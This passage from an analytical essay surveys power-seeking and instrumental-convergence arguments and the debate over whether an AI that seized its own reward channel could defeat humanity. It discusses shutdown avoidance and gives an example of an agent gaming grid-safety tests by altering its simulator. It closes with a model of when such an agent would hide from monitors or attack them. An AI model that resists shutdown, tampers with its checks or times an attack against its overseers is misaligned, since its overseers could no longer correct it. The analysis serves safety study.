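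Bostrom (2012) generalized Omohundro's idea in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because they raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. His list includes self-preservation, keeping the same final goal, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent agent could therefore care only about counting grains of sand and still have reason to compete with people for resources.

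Bostrom considered preserving the goal more basic than survival for a software agent, because a program can move to another machine or leave copies behind. But an agent that has seized control of its reward needs to protect the reward channel more than its goal, because people could take back the channel without changing the goal.

*AI prediction case study 5* tests Omohundro's claim on people. If AIs could have any motivation that people have, then people should show the drives he predicts for AIs. But most people don't maximize anything consistently, and some avoid becoming more rational. The claim therefore needs a further assumption about how single-mindedly an AI pursues its goal. That assumption is explicit in the argument about seized rewards, which starts with an agent that plans rationally to maximize one number.

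### When taking resources is the best plan

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) tries to prove part of Omohundro's claim. It divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region, and some actions need resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. If it values every state of a region equally, it is indifferent to that region. Would it leave such a region alone if people lived there?

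The answer depends on whether the region offers a "cheap lunch", meaning a plan that returns all the resources it uses and produces some new ones. Solar panels are an example, because they take energy to build but later collect more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results:

- If the agent is indifferent to a region and can get a cheap lunch there using only spare resources, at least one of its best plans takes resources from that region.
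- If the new resources would also let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, all its best plans take resources from the region.
- This remains true if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than the region's state could ever matter to it.

They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, in which an agent wants bits to be 1. The agent can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip another bit. If people live in a region of ten bits that the agent doesn't care about, and at least ten bits elsewhere are 0, every optimal plan destroys at least nine of the people's ten bits. An agent that does care about the region will also interfere with it, turning the bits there into 1s or destroying them, whatever arrangement the people preferred.

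In this model, the agent trades with people only if it gains more from trade than from taking what they have. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think Earth probably has enough resources to be worth taking. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and living matter holds about 100 million joules per square metre on average.

However, the model leaves little room for resistance. The agent knows exactly what each action will do, so it never has to risk a fight it might lose, and any gain is enough to justify taking more. But in the earlier energy example, a small chance of losing everything was enough to deter a well-protected agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that their agent stands outside the universe it acts on, so they can represent its death only crudely. Their theorems support the claim that resources are worth taking when it is safe to do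 so, but they don't show that taking them from people would be safe.

### A game with four endings

The best-known power-seeking theorems come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over many possible reward functions. For a state s and a discount factor γ,

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

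V\*(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. E is the average over reward functions, and the factor in front converts a total into an average per step.

For example, an agent in a small game can either stop and stay off forever, or continue into a hallway, pick room A, B or C, and stay there forever. Suppose the rewards for the states are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so the one step in the hallway makes no difference.

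Being off leads to only one future, with an average reward of 1/2, so its power is 1/2. From the hallway, the agent can choose the best of three rooms. The highest of their three random rewards is 3/4 on average, so the hallway's power is 3/4. The agent should continue three quarters of the time, because being off has the highest reward of the four endings only a quarter of the time.

The conclusion holds even if the rewards aren't drawn this way. Any four different rewards, say 0, 1, 5 and 9, can be assigned to the four endings in 24 orders. Of these, 18 put the 9 in one of the rooms and 6 put it on being off. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense, counting the ways to rearrange the rewards among the states.

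Their main theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes. It requires the larger set to contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping the names of some states turns every outcome in the smaller set into one in the larger. In the game, swapping "off" with "room A" turns staying off forever into staying in room A forever, which the agent can do by continuing. The two sets must also share no states with any other long-run outcomes that could be uniquely best. When both conditions hold, the theorem shows that, for an agent that maximizes average reward, at least as many rearrangements favour ending up in the larger set as in the smaller one.

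Shutdown is usually a single state that an agent can't leave, while staying on lets it reach many others. Turner and colleagues conclude that in such environments, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost stays on the "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

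A related theorem holds for every discount factor, but it requires a stricter symmetry, in which the larger set of options contains a step-by-step copy of the smaller set. The hallway example doesn't meet this condition because reaching a room takes one step longer than switching off. An impatient agent might switch off to avoid a hallway with a very low reward.

An action that leads to more power also isn't always the better choice. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. When rewards are random, the action that leads to less power is optimal two thirds of the time. The measure of power is an average, which a few very good outcomes can raise, so seeking power may be the worse choice for most goals.

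The theorems cover avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources to the detriment of others, and they say nobody yet formally understands when seeking power would disempower other agents.

### From perfect agents to trained ones

The theorems also assume that the agent is optimal and can fully observe a finite world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites two later papers that extend them. In one, from 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to agents that can make mistakes. The extended results depend on the agent's decision procedure being retargetable, meaning that a change to its settings, such as its goal, can redirect it to different outcomes. For example, if the agent can be directed to any of three rooms but there is only one way for it to be switched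 off, most settings will send it to a room. This also holds for some procedures that only look for a good enough result.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár studied the effect of training, which rules out many goals. They consider all the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them. If the agent later faces a new choice about shutdown, these goals may favor different options, because the agent never faced that choice in training. They show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent will probably avoid shutdown. This result is closer to a prediction about real systems, but it assumes that training gives the agent a stable goal, and that the goals that fit the training rewards are not biased towards accepting shutdown.

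### One known goal instead of most goals

The argument about seized rewards starts with a single reward function, so it doesn't depend on counting reward functions. Suppose the agent in the small game has covered its camera in room A and gets a reward of 1 there, but gets 0 when it is off. It stays on because 1 is more than 0. It would make the same choice if there were only one room or a thousand ways of being off.

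| | Power-seeking theorems | Argument about seized rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any reward function, along with its rearrangements | A high number from the reward channel |
| Reward when off | Could be the highest of all | Lower than the seized reward, usually 0 |
| Conclusion | Most rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown | This agent gains by lowering the restoration risk |
| What still needs support | Whether a real agent's goal is typical | Whether a real agent has this goal and can act on it safely |

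Knowing the agent's goal makes the conclusion more specific, but the assumptions about that goal have to be right. The theorems would still hold if a quarter of the reward functions favoured switching off, since they only make a claim about most reward functions. But the argument about seized rewards fails if its agent has one of the reward functions in that quarter, for instance because being off is worth as much to it as a seized reward. Ring and Orseau's survival result also depends on how much reward the agent would get in each possible future.

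In the small game, the agent can't leave room A once it enters, so its power falls from 3/4 to 1/2, the same as if it were off. It gives up every other option to stay with its highest reward. The theorems therefore also give no reason to expect an agent to keep gathering power after it has secured its reward. It would do so only if people might come in and take the paper off the camera. The argument therefore needs further assumptions about those people, their chances of success and the agent's means of stopping them.

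Clark's argument about people's power to override an AI doesn't depend on how likely various goals are either. But Clark concedes that showing which way a motive pushes, without showing how strong it is, gives "an incentive, not a prediction". The same is true of the motive to lower restoration risk.

### Which objections carry over?

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, examines what we can expect of Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent whose desires we don't know. According to Clark, Gallow concludes that random desires would bias Sia's choices without guaranteeing any of them. Thorstad adds that Gallow finds some tendency for Sia to keep her options open but doubts that this would lead her to disempower humanity. A world without independent people might offer her fewer options, since she would have fewer agents to interact with.

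That doubt offers little reassurance about an agent that has seized control of its reward. Such an agent values an option only if it might help keep the reward high, and most of what people could offer would have no effect on the reward. Gallow argues more broadly that nobody can derive a dangerous desire for power without substantial assumptions about the agent. The argument about seized rewards does rest on such assumptions, but it makes them explicit, so critics can challenge them directly.

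Thorstad's main objection is that instrumental convergence has to be very strong to support a prediction of catastrophe. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. To support the prediction, an argument has to show that an AI would seek so much power that humanity permanently lost control, not just that power would be useful to the AI or that it would seek some.

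Part of this objection also applies to an agent that cares only about reward. Such an agent has no scruples to hold it back, but it may still want only a limited amount of power. How much it wants depends heavily on how far ahead it looks, as the earlier energy example showed. Thorstad also notes that resisting shutdown is not the same as wanting to disempower humanity. Similarly, an agent can have a reason to guard a camera without having a reason to take over the world.

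Thorstad also objects to the method of counting. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with a group of states called Dreamland. The agent can never leave Dreamland, but it can do something harmless there, such as count sheep in different ways. If Dreamland has four states and the game still has three rooms, a randomly placed top reward falls in Dreamland four times out of seven. The same reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown now predicts that most agents will choose to count sheep forever. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all these ways of counting sheep about equally, but then we can no longer infer much about what the agent will do from the number of states.

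This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast. It doesn't affect the argument about an AI that takes control of its own reward, because one outcome with a reward of 1 is better than a thousand with a reward of 0.

Thorstad also denies that rearranged goals reveal much about an agent's likely behaviour. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Most rearrangements of his values might favour some crime against her, but he isn't harmless by luck, because his upbringing didn't pick his values at random. Training, similarly, doesn't pick an AI's goals at random. For an AI that seizes control of its reward, the question is then whether training on reward produces an agent that wants reward. Turner, lead author on the power-seeking theorems, is also one of the best-known sceptics on that question, having written *Reward is not the optimization target*.

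Thorstad offers some evidence that training can teach moderation. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the idea that an AI would be too literal to understand what people mean, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that understands people and wants something else.

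Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney imagines an agent with randomly chosen goals that must choose between two situations. One situation gives the agent more power if it lets the agent bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that the other allows, and others as well. Tarsney proves that the agent is then more likely to choose the situation with more power. If that situation extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. Survival usually gives an agent more power in the basic sense defined above, since a living agent can get roughly the same results as a dead one by doing nothing.

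But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. An agent might fortify a building on Earth or leave for an asteroid, and each choice could allow outcomes that the other rules out. Tarsney shows that we often can't rank such options by power without knowing something about the agent's goals, which limits what we can predict about an unknown agent. We do know the goal of an agent that has seized its reward, so we can compare the two plans by their restoration risk and the reward lost in carrying them out. Tarsney also argues that the thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal.

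In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler raise the narrower objection that instrumental rationality requires an agent to pursue suitable means to the goals it has, but not to preserve those goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal of its own. This may be right about what rationality requires, but an agent that scores every plan by its present goal will still usually reject a plan to change that goal. The objection also hardly affects the case of an AI that has seized control of its reward, because undoing the seizure wouldn't change the AI's goal.

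### Catastrophe from a fixed objective

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a similar warning in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* without relying on power-seeking or shutdown. They call an objective consequentialist if it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. Designers can't write down everything they care about, so the agent maximizes an imperfect substitute. They examine how much information the substitute must contain to be safe.

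Its definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best result one can expect from a policy chosen without any information about the world or what people want. A robot with an untrained neural network, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the best result one can expect when a very capable agent maximizes an objective that contains no information about what people want. A superintelligent robot with such an objective might make the world unlivable for people. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold, V†, between these baselines.

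Let r\* be what the designers really want and r̂ the objective they give the agent. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent can reach the safety threshold only if

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left side is how many bits of information r̂ contains about r\*. On the right, p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a specific outcome, averaged over the worlds it might be in, for the outcome with the highest average. D measures how far apart two probabilities are, in bits, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the results behind V̄.

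The factor 1/p is there because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable. If only one in a million safe outcomes turns out to be achievable, they would have to give the agent a list of about a million before they could expect one to work.

How alarming the result is depends on the numbers. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, the size of an ordinary book in plain text. If p is one in a billion billion, it needs about 290 petabytes. Marklund and colleagues think real tasks are closer to the second case. They estimate that describing a single safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that designers might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

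However, the theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences aren't like that, since a description as short as "everyone is dead" rules out an enormous number of outcomes, no matter how the rest of the universe looks. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes with the same value, and argue that the requirement remains huge if all the outcomes in a group tend to be possible or impossible together. But they still treat the groups as independent of one another and leave richer kinds of generalization to future work.

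They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which says that even an objective with very little information can produce a better result than V₀ if the designers limit how hard the agent optimizes it. Designers could also keep correcting the objective while the agent works, which the main theorem doesn't allow for. Many current models stop learning before release, so they may not be maximizing a fixed objective when people use them.

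In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent that runs an electricity grid comes close to seizing its reward. The agent is scored on how few power cuts occur and how many safety tests its code passes. Most cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid, so the agent makes that equipment less sensitive. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Its scores look excellent, but the risk of a disastrous blackout grows.

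An agent that pursues only the number on its camera also has an objective that contains almost no information about what people want. That alone doesn't show that maximizing the number would be catastrophic. In the model, an uninformed objective is dangerous because it picks out an outcome unrelated to what people value, and nearly all such outcomes are bad. The camera's number doesn't pick out a single outcome, since the camera can show a 1 whether the world is wrecked or people are thriving. To conclude that the agent would wreck the world, one still has to show that doing so makes the camera safer.

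## Could such an agent win a contest against humanity?

An agent that has seized its reward may have good reason to stop people from interfering but still fail to do so. Cohen and colleagues address this by assuming that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, "if winning is possible". This is their sixth assumption, and Cohen repeats it in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

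Whether such an agent could win depends a lot on the contest and the starting position. Even a superintelligence couldn't beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, which is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Ismail (2022), in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, mentions that the same is true of checkers. The world's best chess program can't win if it starts with only its king, because a lone king can't give checkmate. In a contest with a machine, people would start with most of the resources, including the armies, the factories and the power stations that keep the machine running.

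### Is the assumption true by definition?

Cohen uses "sufficiently advanced" to describe an agent that could take over the world if it tried. An agent can kill everyone only if people can't shut it down once they notice that something is wrong. He reasons that if people can't destroy it even with conventional weapons, it must have taken over the infrastructure that matters in a war, which is what he means by taking over the world.

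That definition makes the assumption very hard to deny. Cohen more or less accepts this, writing that the assumption amounts to saying that "dangerous AI" is a coherent concept. He gives only a 5 percent chance that it fails for at least 1 percent of the extremely advanced agents that incautious developers run. He is surer of this assumption than of any other, but the figure doesn't measure how likely anyone is to build such an agent. Cohen says that people who find the concept coherent but expect nobody ever to build one should instead dispute his 3 percent chance that, without laws against it, fewer than ten groups will ever run such agents carelessly.

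He also claims, not as a matter of definition, that very advanced agents would easily outwit people in a contest over resources and infrastructure. He declines to comment on "merely Einstein-level agents".

An agent could work out, years before it could defeat an army, that covering the camera's lens raises its reward. So evidence that a real system reasons well about where its reward comes from is not evidence that it could win. Cohen and colleagues had stated this condition more openly in their earlier paper on BoMAI, the reinforcement learning (RL) agent in the sealed room, which discusses what follows "if the RL agent manages to take over the world".

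Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report as saying that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Before they could, they would have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously.

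Some people in the AI industry think AI could soon be capable of winning such a contest. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate that combines the chance that an AI would try with the chance that it would succeed. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

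### Three kinds of victory

"Winning" could mean at least three things here, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

| Outcome | What the agent has to do | What people have left |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its reward channel | Hold one camera and one computer against everyone who tries to take them back | Nearly everything, including the chance to try again |
| It disempowers people for good | Make sure that nobody can ever build up the means to interfere | Their lives, and perhaps a comfortable existence |
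| It kills everyone | Reach every last community, and run its own machines afterwards | Nothing |

In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would die out, provided that an agent can gain so much power and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat humans in head-to-head competition. But an agent that met both conditions might stop at the first or second outcome if it didn't want all the available energy.

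Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly distinguish permanent disempowerment from extinction. They define permanent disempowerment as humanity's lasting loss of any meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course, with no realistic way to regain it. This could happen gradually, without any disaster, as people hand more and more decisions to AI. Showing that an AI could cause enormous damage is not enough to show that it could kill everyone, because people live in many places under different conditions, and some might adapt even after an unprecedented catastrophe.

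### Numbers and dependence

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, is one of the best-known arguments that AIs could win such a contest. He uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. He leaves aside why they would want to.

Karnofsky first summarizes Bostrom's account of how an AI could defeat humanity, in which an AI far more intelligent than people improves itself, manipulates humans and invents weapons that human armies can't match. Then he argues that AIs no smarter than people could also win, because there could be so many of them. Developing a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky calculates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the size of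 the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware.

Karnofsky argues that we should worry about the AIs even though they would have no bodies. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilization using only the internet, and says we would worry about those humans.

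Karnofsky's argument contradicts Cohen's view that human-level AI isn't an existential threat by itself. But it depends on several hundred million copies working together, which Karnofsky assumes they would. This assumption is doubtful for agents that seize their rewards, because copies with separate memories might be rivals. To work together, they would need a shared reward channel or some reason to expect that cooperating would make each of them safer.

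Karnofsky has come to stress this difficulty. By July 2025 he was working at Anthropic. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that many of the obstacles to a takeover might come from the difficulty of coordination between AIs at different companies. But he thought that if almost all AIs were trying to take over, people would be in serious trouble even if the AIs' reasons differed.

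Karnofsky also argues that people would do much to put AIs in a position to take control. Companies profit from AI, so he expects them to use it throughout the economy, including in robots and weapons. He told 80,000 Hours that by the time AIs write everyone's code and everyone trusts them, "things are over before they start". *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) quotes and then criticizes a similar scenario from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In it, a group of rogue AI agents gradually gains control of the company that runs them and of the development of later systems. If governments and armies depend fully on those systems by then, the agents could seize military power.

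### What board games show

Computers have overtaken people in many contests. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo beat a top Go professional in 2016. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that a weaker player can be confident that a stronger one will win without being able to predict how. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves themselves.

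A much better planner might find a way to win that people can't think of, so being unable to describe the winning plan is not a good reason to dismiss an AI victory. The AI might also give little warning before it won. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, wrote that AlphaGo's games looked evenly matched to human players, although the machine won in the end. He soon added that the way AlphaGo lost the fourth game had at least partly invalidated this observation. AlphaGo still won the match 4–1, but an agent that lost one round against humanity might not get another.

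Ismail notes that about 20 games may be enough to show which of two chess players is better, but that backgammon takes more because dice can give the weaker player a win. Suppose one player wins 55 percent of the time. Over 1,001 games, that player is more than 99.9 percent certain to win the majority. But a war against humanity would be closer to a single game, and in a single game the weaker player still has a 45 percent chance.

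An agent facing humanity also wouldn't know everything that armies, companies and engineers had noticed. Hidden information doesn't make people safe, since by 2019 a program had reached superhuman strength at six-player poker, where players can't see one another's cards. But poker has fixed rules and the same 52 cards in every deck, and a program can practise on as many hands as it needs.

In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, objects to the comparison with chess. He accepts that machines could become better than the best of us. In chess, he writes, we can be sure that the smarter player will win, even if we can't predict how. But in the physical world, he argues, someone has to haul the materials, and a global operation is hard to prepare in secret. He complains that stories of AI-caused extinction explain the computer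 science at length but cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs.

Kaveh is right that our confidence in chess programs doesn't automatically carry over to a contest against humanity, because it comes from watching them win thousands of times under the same rules. But a large enough gap in skill leaves little to luck, and nobody now expects to win even one game against the best chess programs. Nobody knows how large the gap could become in war or politics, where missing information and the time it takes to build things would limit even a perfect player.

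### Armies and factories

According to Steckler, a former company commander, an AI could overcome the armed forces by taking control of their weapons, building its own, or getting them to stand down through threats or persuasion. He thinks the first is much harder than people in AI safety suppose. The US military has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its equipment, which they keep physically secure and off the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and says that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. If he is right, even the takeover of the internet that Amodei warned about would leave most of the army's weapons under human control.

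This could change as armies adopt more AI, but they adopt new technology slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI, and people still have to launch them.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of a military takeover within a few years. It does less damage to Cohen's argument, which sets no limit on how long the step from human-level AI to a dangerously advanced one might take. Steckler replies that people would use the extra time to become more alert to the danger. Whether that is enough depends on what Sienicki and Sienicki call the capability-control gap:

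G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control is people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Delay narrows the gap only if control improves faster than capability. There is no agreed way to measure either quantity, so we can use the formula to state the problem but not yet to calculate the gap. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may be stronger than they need to be.

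An agent that only wants to keep its reward channel might not have to defeat an army. Karnofsky suggests that AIs, like many small countries today, could gain enough allies and destructive power to make people hesitate to attack them. This would be a stalemate, and people could still try to restore the intended setup later.

An AI building an arsenal would face physical delays. If a factory takes two years to plan and build, and design accounts for six months of that, an AI that finishes the design instantly still has to wait 18 months. Hundreds of millions of copies of the AI could work on better construction methods in the meantime, so the delay might shrink over time, but the first factories would be slow to build and visible.

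Steckler's most general argument is that an AI might overcome any one of these obstacles but is unlikely to overcome them all. For example, if there were five obstacles and the AI had an independent 50 percent chance of overcoming each, its chance of overcoming all five would be about 3 percent.

The chances probably aren't independent, because an AI that is clever enough to get past one obstacle is more likely to get past the next. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the AI is capable enough to get past each obstacle 95 percent of the time, and that otherwise it gets past each about 39 percent of the time. Each obstacle would still stop it half the time, but its chance of getting past all five rises to about 16 percent. Sienicki and Sienicki add that blocking one pathway leaves others to examine. Steckler's argument therefore counts more against any particular story than against an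 AI victory by some route.

### Could it manage without people?

Even a successful attack could ruin an attacker that still depended on human industry. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that if everyone on Earth suddenly died, an AI in something like today's society would probably be doomed too. The specialized chips that AI uses last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it through apprenticeship, and other organizations have struggled to copy it.

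An AI with capable robots would still need people to make its chips at first. Most people's hands can do everything a chip engineer's can, but most people don't know how to make chips. An AI could work out the missing skills in theory, but it would be risking its whole future if it relied on them without testing them. Testing them would mean running its own chip factory, which people would notice much more easily than lies about its goals. It could also force or persuade the right people to keep working, but it would need many specialists around the world to cooperate.

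A reader of the AI Impacts essay agreed that an AI would need people for at least some time, but objected that the essay doesn't try to consider the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious ways to ease it, such as stockpiling chips or running old ones more gently. An agent with a modest aim would also need much less than a whole economy. A camera, a computer and a store of spare parts might last a long time, although they would eventually run out, which would matter to a very patient agent.

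An AI's dependence on human industry makes it much harder for the AI to kill everyone soon. It is a weaker obstacle to disempowering people, since disempowered people could still maintain the electrical grid. The obstacle also weakens as companies automate their factories, which they have reason to do regardless of any AI's goals.

### People would have AI too

Many companies and governments have AI systems that they could use to find and stop a rogue one. Karnofsky originally replied that this balance of power wouldn't help if the AIs were willing to coordinate against people, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of the AIs compared with that of humans. By 2025 he was more hopeful. He told 80,000 Hours that several responsible companies could have their AIs detect and counter rogue ones, and that the side with 90 percent of the resources has usually won. People could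 also run huge numbers of copies of a trustworthy human-level AI, which could do millions of person-years of safety work in a few months, before anything more capable arrived.

Ismail's paper contains a mathematical result about one form of such help. It proves that four assumptions can't all be true:

- The machine can't perfectly predict what the person will do.
- The person can see the machine's strategy.
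- The person makes the best possible response to it.
- The machine is superhuman, which means roughly that it does better than the person in some games and never does worse in any.

If you drop any one of these assumptions, the contradiction disappears. Chess illustrates the idea behind the contradiction. Suppose you play two games against a chess program, one with each colour, and at every move you can look up what the program would do in your place. If you copy it, both games go the same way with the colours reversed, so at worst you tie overall.

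Outside chess, the two sides don't have equal resources, and knowing how to stop an attack is useless without the means to do it. An agent that had seized its reward would also try to hide its plans. Still, the result is a reason to let people inspect advanced systems closely. Ismail recommends giving selected AI researchers access to superhuman machine research and restricting access to data that would make people easier to predict.

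Whether other AIs would side with people depends on how developers train them. If they also want only high reward, they may help only while people control that reward, and Cohen expects two such agents to share their defences with each other and exclude people. Cohen mainly hopes to prevent the contest. In his deliberately optimistic estimate, humanity has a 61 percent chance of surviving, and 48 of those percentage points come from scenarios in which people stop anyone from running dangerous agents. Those 48 points include 13 for scenarios in which a group does this using a very advanced AI that violates at least one of his assumptions.

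### Killing everyone

In a 2025 study, the RAND Corporation, a research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could kill everyone, the most extreme outcome of such a contest. It did not examine whether an AI would try. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out.

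They found that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all 12,000-plus warheads in the world. They couldn't rule out engineered pandemics or deliberate heating of the climate, but each would be immensely hard to carry out. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. Isolated communities would be especially hard to reach.

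The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed: the objective of causing human extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to the study, argues that extinction becomes much easier to cause once people have lost control. An AI that already ruled a population could order some people to kill others, as human rulers have done in many genocides, and it could take as long as it liked. This is a good reply to the claim that people are too dispersed to wipe out, but it assumes that the AI has already disempowered them, which Steckler doubts.

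An agent that has taken control of its reward doesn't need to meet RAND's standard. If 800,000 people survived in scattered villages, they would have little chance of taking back a well-guarded computer. The agent would have no reason to hunt them down unless it was extremely patient or expected them to rebuild.

Such an agent would also lack the first item on RAND's list, the objective of causing extinction. Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. But those scenarios cover nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, while Cohen and Hutter expect people to die because the agent takes the energy they need to live. An agent could do that without aiming to kill anyone, though it would still need machines that run without human help and control of the physical world.

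## Would it hide, wait or attack?

An agent that wants to protect its reward from people doesn't have to fight them. It could seize the reward channel and hide the change so that nobody investigates. It could do honest work until it is strong enough to seize the channel safely. Or it could openly try to end people's power to interfere. The model of restoration risk can illustrate when each option brings the most reward.

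### When attacking beats keeping quiet

Suppose the agent has already seized its reward, and that restoration would leave it with no reward at all. If it keeps quiet, its position is worth V(h), the model's value for a restoration risk of h. If it attacks and wins, nobody can ever take the channel back, so its position is worth V(0). If it loses, it gets nothing. With a chance p of winning, attacking is worth p × V(0), which is better than keeping quiet when

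p > V(h)/V(0) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γh).

The table gives this threshold for three discount factors.

| Restoration risk per step (h) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 91% | 1% |

The agent with γ = 0.9 would attack only if it were almost certain to win. With γ = 0.999, the agent would need at least an even chance of winning if people would take about a thousand steps to catch it, but it would attack with a one-in-ten chance if they would take about a hundred. The most patient agent would attack even with a very poor chance of winning, because keeping quiet would get it so little of the reward it could have.

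Closer monitoring can therefore backfire once an agent has seized its reward. Suppose the agent has γ = 0.999 and a 20 percent chance of winning. It hides at h = 0.001, but attacks if people search harder and h rises to 0.01. To prevent the attack, they would also need to push its chance of winning below 9 percent, for instance by cutting its access to other machines before they begin the search. Monitoring an agent that hasn't yet seized anything doesn't have this drawback, and may prevent the seizure.

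The threshold also depends on what people do with an agent they catch. If they would put it back to work whether they found the paper themselves or had to defeat the agent first, the threshold stays the same, because losing leaves the agent no worse off than getting caught. If they would scrap an agent that attacked but let a quiet one go back to work for a reward of 0.5 per step, the threshold rises from 50 to 75 percent at γ = 0.999 and h = 0.001.

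The rule assumes that winning removes all risk. If hardware faults or surviving opponents left a risk of 0.0001 per step, the same agent would need a 55 percent chance of winning instead of 50.

### Easy and hard bids for power

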